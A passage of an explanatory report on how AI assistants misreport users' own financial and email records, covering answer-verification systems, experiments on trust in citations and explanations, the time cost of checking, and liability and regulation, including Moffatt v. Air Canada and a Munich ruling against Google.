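The test covered public facts and models with no more than 15 billion parameters. With personal records, a remembered figure would probably come from an earlier conversation instead of training. A developer could check for this by changing one payment in a copy of the records and asking for the total again, which should change by the same amount. This check requires a second answer for every question, so it suits occasional audits better than everyday use.

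### Can the figure be recalculated?

Recalculating a figure takes little work when the amounts are already in separate fields, as they are in bank data. A program can add the four dental entries and reject an answer of $295. It can also recover the right amount if the assistant misread $85 as $58, provided the program takes the payment from the record and not from the assistant's answer.

Bad arithmetic may be a small part of the problem, however. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 of AI agents' wrong answers to questions about companies' finances. A language model sorted the answers by main cause, attributing 145 (76%) to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two (1%) to errors such as a wrong sum or sign. In one case, an agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.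 Nobody checked the model's sorting by hand, but it would have to be very inaccurate for arithmetic to be the main cause.

FinVerify therefore checks the inputs as well as the calculation. A language model identifies the figures behind an answer and finds a quotation for each one. A program discards any quotation that is not in the evidence or does not contain the figure. Other programs then check the dates, units, calculations and financial definitions. The system accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies. It rejects the answer if a check finds a definite error, and abstains if there is too little evidence to decide.

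Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language-model judge on 357 answers, of which 167 were right and 190 were wrong.

| Decision | FinVerify | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 69 | 155 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 21 | 120 |
| Rejected a right answer | 65 | 12 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 135 | 69 |
| Abstained | 67 | 1 |

FinVerify let through far fewer wrong answers, but it accepted only 41% of the right ones. It rejected 99 more wrong answers than the judge did, and 86 more right ones. It is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does at least 0.87 times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good. Someone about to make a large payment might accept that trade, but someone who only wants a rough idea of their spending might be frustrated if the assistant withheld more than half of its correct answers.

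The comparison probably makes FinVerify look better than it is. FinVerify had access to tables from the companies' annual reports that the judge did not have. Guan and colleagues also developed its error categories from the same 190 wrong answers, so it may do less well on new errors.

The data are company filings, not personal accounts. Filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission label each figure, and many specify which figures make up a total. In a separate test on such filings, one wrong answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. Four figures from the filing added up to exactly that amount, but FinVerify rejected the answer because the company's own formula included a fifth, $4,804 million of inventory, which brought the total to $13,750 million.

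### The payment that nobody cited

Like the Texas Instruments figure, the $200 dental total leaves out one item. But no official formula lists the payments that belong in a person's dental bill. The three cited entries exist and add up to $200, and any quotations from them can be accurate. The answer passes all four checks because they cover only the records the assistant cited.

A program could search the account again and recalculate the total. This would help if the first search had stopped too early. But if both searches looked for the word "dentist" and the October payment was listed under "Harbour Oral Health", the second would also miss it and produce $200. The matching totals might make the user more confident in the wrong figure.

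Bank balances can reveal some missing entries. If the opening balance plus all the transactions doesn't equal the closing balance, something is missing or wrong. But a match covers only that account and wouldn't reveal a payment from a card the user never linked. It also wouldn't show which transactions were for dental work.

Claims that something is missing from the records are even harder to check through citations. The Claude agent that missed the reply in message 28 would still have been wrong if it had linked to the right thread and accurately quoted the messages it had read.

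## Harm and responsibility when the answer is wrong

The incorrect $200 dental total can pass every citation check and reach the user. Whether it does harm depends on how they use it. Someone who was only curious loses nothing, but someone who copies it onto an insurance claim might not be repaid for the $85 visit.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

If an assistant wrongly says that the user has paid the electricity bill, the user does nothing, and the first sign of trouble may be a late fee. If it wrongly says that the bill is unpaid, the user will probably go to the electricity company's website to pay and find that nothing is due. The first mistake is more dangerous because it leaves the user with no reason to check. An out-of-date balance has the same effect when the user seems to have enough money, because they see no reason to spend less.

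A wrong tax figure can take longer to notice. If a freelancer asks an assistant for their income for the year and its search misses a $2,000 invoice, they may leave that amount off their tax return. At a tax rate of 22%, they would underpay by $440 and might owe interest and a penalty by the time the tax office finds the error.

Sometimes a wrong answer harms someone who never used the assistant. The Claude agent that missed the reply in message 28 could have led its user to accuse a colleague of ignoring them.

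An assistant's error can also enter the records it later searches. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for the office-move budget, gets an outdated figure of £40,000 and pastes it into a project report. A year later, another employee asks the same question and the assistant finds that report. Its wrong answer now matches a real document, so it would score well on faithfulness and pass a citation check.

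A similar problem occurs in medicine, where AI tools draft notes that later doctors read. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which the drafts often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted. Medical students who used the drafts to revise notes they had already written generally maintained the quality of their notes, but a doctor who relies on the tool may not have written a version first.

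The table separates what people have documented from what is only plausible.

| Route to harm | The wrong answer | The damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill believed paid | Plausible | Plausible |
| Overdraft after an out-of-date balance | Plausible, given the known delays in bank data | Plausible |
| Wrong tax figure | Documented for general tax questions, not for users' own records | Plausible |
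| Colleague accused of not replying | Documented | Plausible |
| Error copied into a later document | Documented for clinical notes and published quotations | Documented for quotations |

The last entry refers to a journalist who, according to Axios, lost their job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented. Documented losses from the other routes are hard to find. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Bad advice is a different fault from a misread bank record, so the survey doesn't show how much money people lose because of misread records.

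### Are errors about private records worse?

One reason to think so is that the answer seems to come from the account itself. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) makes a similar point about customer service, where an invented policy looks authoritative because it comes through the company's own support channel. Another reason is that nobody outside the account can correct the error. Thousands of people can notice if a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, but usually only one person sees a false statement about an electricity bill.

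When an assistant misreports a user's own records, the damage is limited because the error usually misleads only the person who asked, rather than the many people a public error can mislead. The user may also already know the truth, as Kevin Roose did when Bard invented an email from him. If not, they can open the record to check, while someone asking about medieval history often can't consult the original source.

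Users may not notice a wrong answer about their own records, even when they can open those records and check. People often ask because they have forgotten what the records contain. They can check an answer about one email by opening it, but to find a payment missing from a year's dental total, they would have to read a year of statements from every card. They also need a reason to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and one participant said they did so only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. A dental total of $200 would seem neither, so that participant would probably not check it.

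The claim that these errors are especially harmful seems right when the assistant misreports a total or wrongly says the user has nothing to do. It is much less convincing when the user remembers the fact or can confirm it with one click.

### Experiments on trust in wrong answers

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles checking an assistant's answer against a document. In it, 162 people each marked 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

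The published averages make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, that share is

(acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Help available | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
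| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

People who read an AI explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers and nearly all of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was not significantly lower. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary explanations, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. But an assistant that explains its own $200 total is doing much the same thing. The three paragraphs also came from the right article, so that group's good result doesn't show that people can notice when the search has missed a record.

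In a much larger experiment, people trusted wrong answers even without such help. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave wrong answers an average accuracy rating of 3.63 and right answers 3.78.

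Some screenshots also showed the chatbot's level of confidence or its sources, but no two versions differed significantly in how accurate the answer seemed to people. This is evidence against blaming confidence labels for misplaced trust, since people already found the wrong answers believable without them.

Two other experiments tested citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on public affairs. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link, and trust fell by only 0.021 points. That drop could easily be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a drop about half the size of the original gain.

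*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked their own questions. Their average trust, on a 1-to-10 scale, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some people were given random links taken from other people's questions as citations. The paper concludes that citations increased trust even then, but by its own estimates the gain shrank from 0.39 points to about 0.13. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, so the results are less certain than they appear.

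Both citation effects are small, and both experiments varied the links but not the accuracy of the answers. They support only the limited conclusion that a link can reassure people who don't open it. However, according to *PaperTrail* (2026), an earlier study found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. None of these experiments used people's own records. With those, the effects might be weaker because people know more about the subject, or stronger because the source is their own bank.

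### The time it takes to check

In the survey that accompanied Warren and colleagues' experiment, about 95% of 1,000 AI users said they verified answers at least some of the time but not always. Studies that observe users find that they check any given answer much less often. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time, more than users of the other systems tested.

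Checking only some answers may be a reasonable use of people's time. Suppose one answer in 50 is wrong and each check takes 45.8 seconds, as it did with the full article. Someone who checks everything spends about 38 minutes checking for each wrong answer. If they still accept 26% of the wrong answers, they spend about 52 minutes for each error they catch. That is worthwhile for a tax return but not for last month's spending on coffee. As assistants improve, each error will take longer to catch, so people will probably check less.

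Checking AI output can take professionals a lot of time. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their working sessions thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the hours that an AI tool saves. It also reports research that found service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

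### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement to a customer comes from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied within the deadline and got no refund.

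The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care,
- the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading,
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it,
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and
- they had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

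The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, but two C$10 addition errors left the award C$20 too low.

The ruling has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether well-drafted terms could have protected the airline.

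Moffatt v. Air Canada concerned a policy that Air Canada wrote and Moffatt had no other reason to know. A mistake about a customer's own records would differ mainly in whether the customer reasonably relied on it. If a bank's chatbot wrongly reports that a customer has paid their electricity bill, the bank could argue that the customer ought to know what they paid. The customer could answer, as the tribunal did, that they shouldn't have to check one part of the bank's service against another. That answer seems stronger if the chatbot misreported a total over many payments than if it misreported a single large payment made the day before.

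The small sums may also keep such disputes from reaching a tribunal. Few people would pay C$125 in fees to recover a C$30 late charge, even if they would get the fees back by winning.

### The Munich ruling against Google

In June 2026, a German court held Google directly liable for statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected Google's defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Google said it planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, so the ruling may not stand.

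The false statements were about the publishers, so the publishers are more like the colleague wrongly accused of not replying than the user who relied on a wrong bank total. The colleague would still have a harder case, because the publishers could point to summaries on a public search page, while only one person may have seen the assistant's message.

The court's view of source links could extend to private records. If a company can't excuse a false summary of public web pages by pointing to its links, links probably shouldn't excuse a false summary of someone's private mail either. But German law on public statements may not apply to a private answer, and courts in other countries don't have to follow the ruling.

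### What financial regulators expect

Regulators have focused on the firms they already supervise. In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a report, *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, that banks risked breaking consumer protection law if their chatbots gave customers inaccurate information. The report creates no new duties, so its effect now depends on whether anyone enforces the laws it describes.

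FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, covered generative AI in its December 2025 annual oversight report. Chen (2026) writes in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* that brokers must now approve each use of AI in advance and have people review what it tells customers. "Must" is probably too strong, because FINRA's annual reports explain existing rules and good practice without creating new requirements. The reports also don't apply to a bank's checking accounts or to a technology company that isn't a broker.

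Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says it plans no extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. According to RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA's 2026 rules affect AI and communications*, the FCA still holds firms that use AI accountable for what happens to their customers. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a parliamentary committee concluded in January 2026 that regulators were not doing enough about AI in finance.

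General-purpose chatbots are the main gap in regulation. The Mills Review, a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA, recommended that the regulator take no more than six months to examine AI models outside its rules. Denník Štandard's *Artificial intelligence advises people on financial matters* says many users don't realise that these chatbots lack the legal protections of regulated services. Chen reports that in October 2026 the FCA asked AI providers to put clear disclaimers on financial guidance but did not extend its powers to cover general-purpose chatbots.

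### The bank's assistant and someone else's

When an assistant falsely tells a customer "You've paid your electricity bill," the customer's position can depend on whose assistant made the error. If it was the bank's own, the bank holds the record, runs the chatbot and is already regulated. The reasoning in *Moffatt* fits fairly well, because the chatbot is part of the bank's service.

If ChatGPT gives a wrong answer, the bank may have supplied accurate data, but Plaid may have passed it on late or ChatGPT may have misread it. The user can prove the answer was wrong by comparing it with a statement, but can't easily prove whose fault it was because only the companies can see which records reached the model. British financial firms also find such arrangements unclear. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that members asked how the Consumer Duty, the FCA's standard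 for the treatment of retail customers, applies when an unregulated technology company is involved.

OpenAI tells users of its finance feature that they are responsible for their financial decisions. It adds that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, meaning it has no legal duty to put the user's interests first, and that its responses are for information and planning only. These terms fit a question such as whether to pay off a loan early, where the user has to weigh the options. They fit less well when the user asks whether a payment went through. If ChatGPT wrongly says it did, the user still decides not to pay again, but bases that decision on a false statement of fact.

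### The case for disclaimers

Companies can reasonably argue that users should bear some of the responsibility. All assistants make mistakes, and the user often has the best chance of catching them. For example, only the user may know that they also paid the dentist from another card. If companies had to compensate users for every wrong total, they might withdraw the feature or make it so cautious that, like the FinVerify checker, it withheld many correct answers. Disclaimers can also change behaviour. *PaperTrail* cites an experiment in which simple warnings that stayed on the screen were effective.

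A general warning appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. It may make them trust every answer a little less. Li and Aral found a similar effect when they highlighted parts of answers according to how well other web pages supported them. Trust fell by 0.157 points on average, even when the highlighting marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones. People also spent about five seconds less on each question, and a warning with that effect would be a poor substitute for checking the answer.

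A general disclaimer also leaves the user to find problems that the company can often see more easily. The user doesn't know that the search stopped after the first page or that a connector returned only the start of an email thread, but the company's software may have that information. It would be fairer to hold the user responsible for a card they never linked, and the company responsible for a gap that its software detected but didn't report.

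A warning that names the card that has stopped updating would make it workable to share responsibility with users, because they could act on it, which they can't do with a general warning that "AI can make mistakes."
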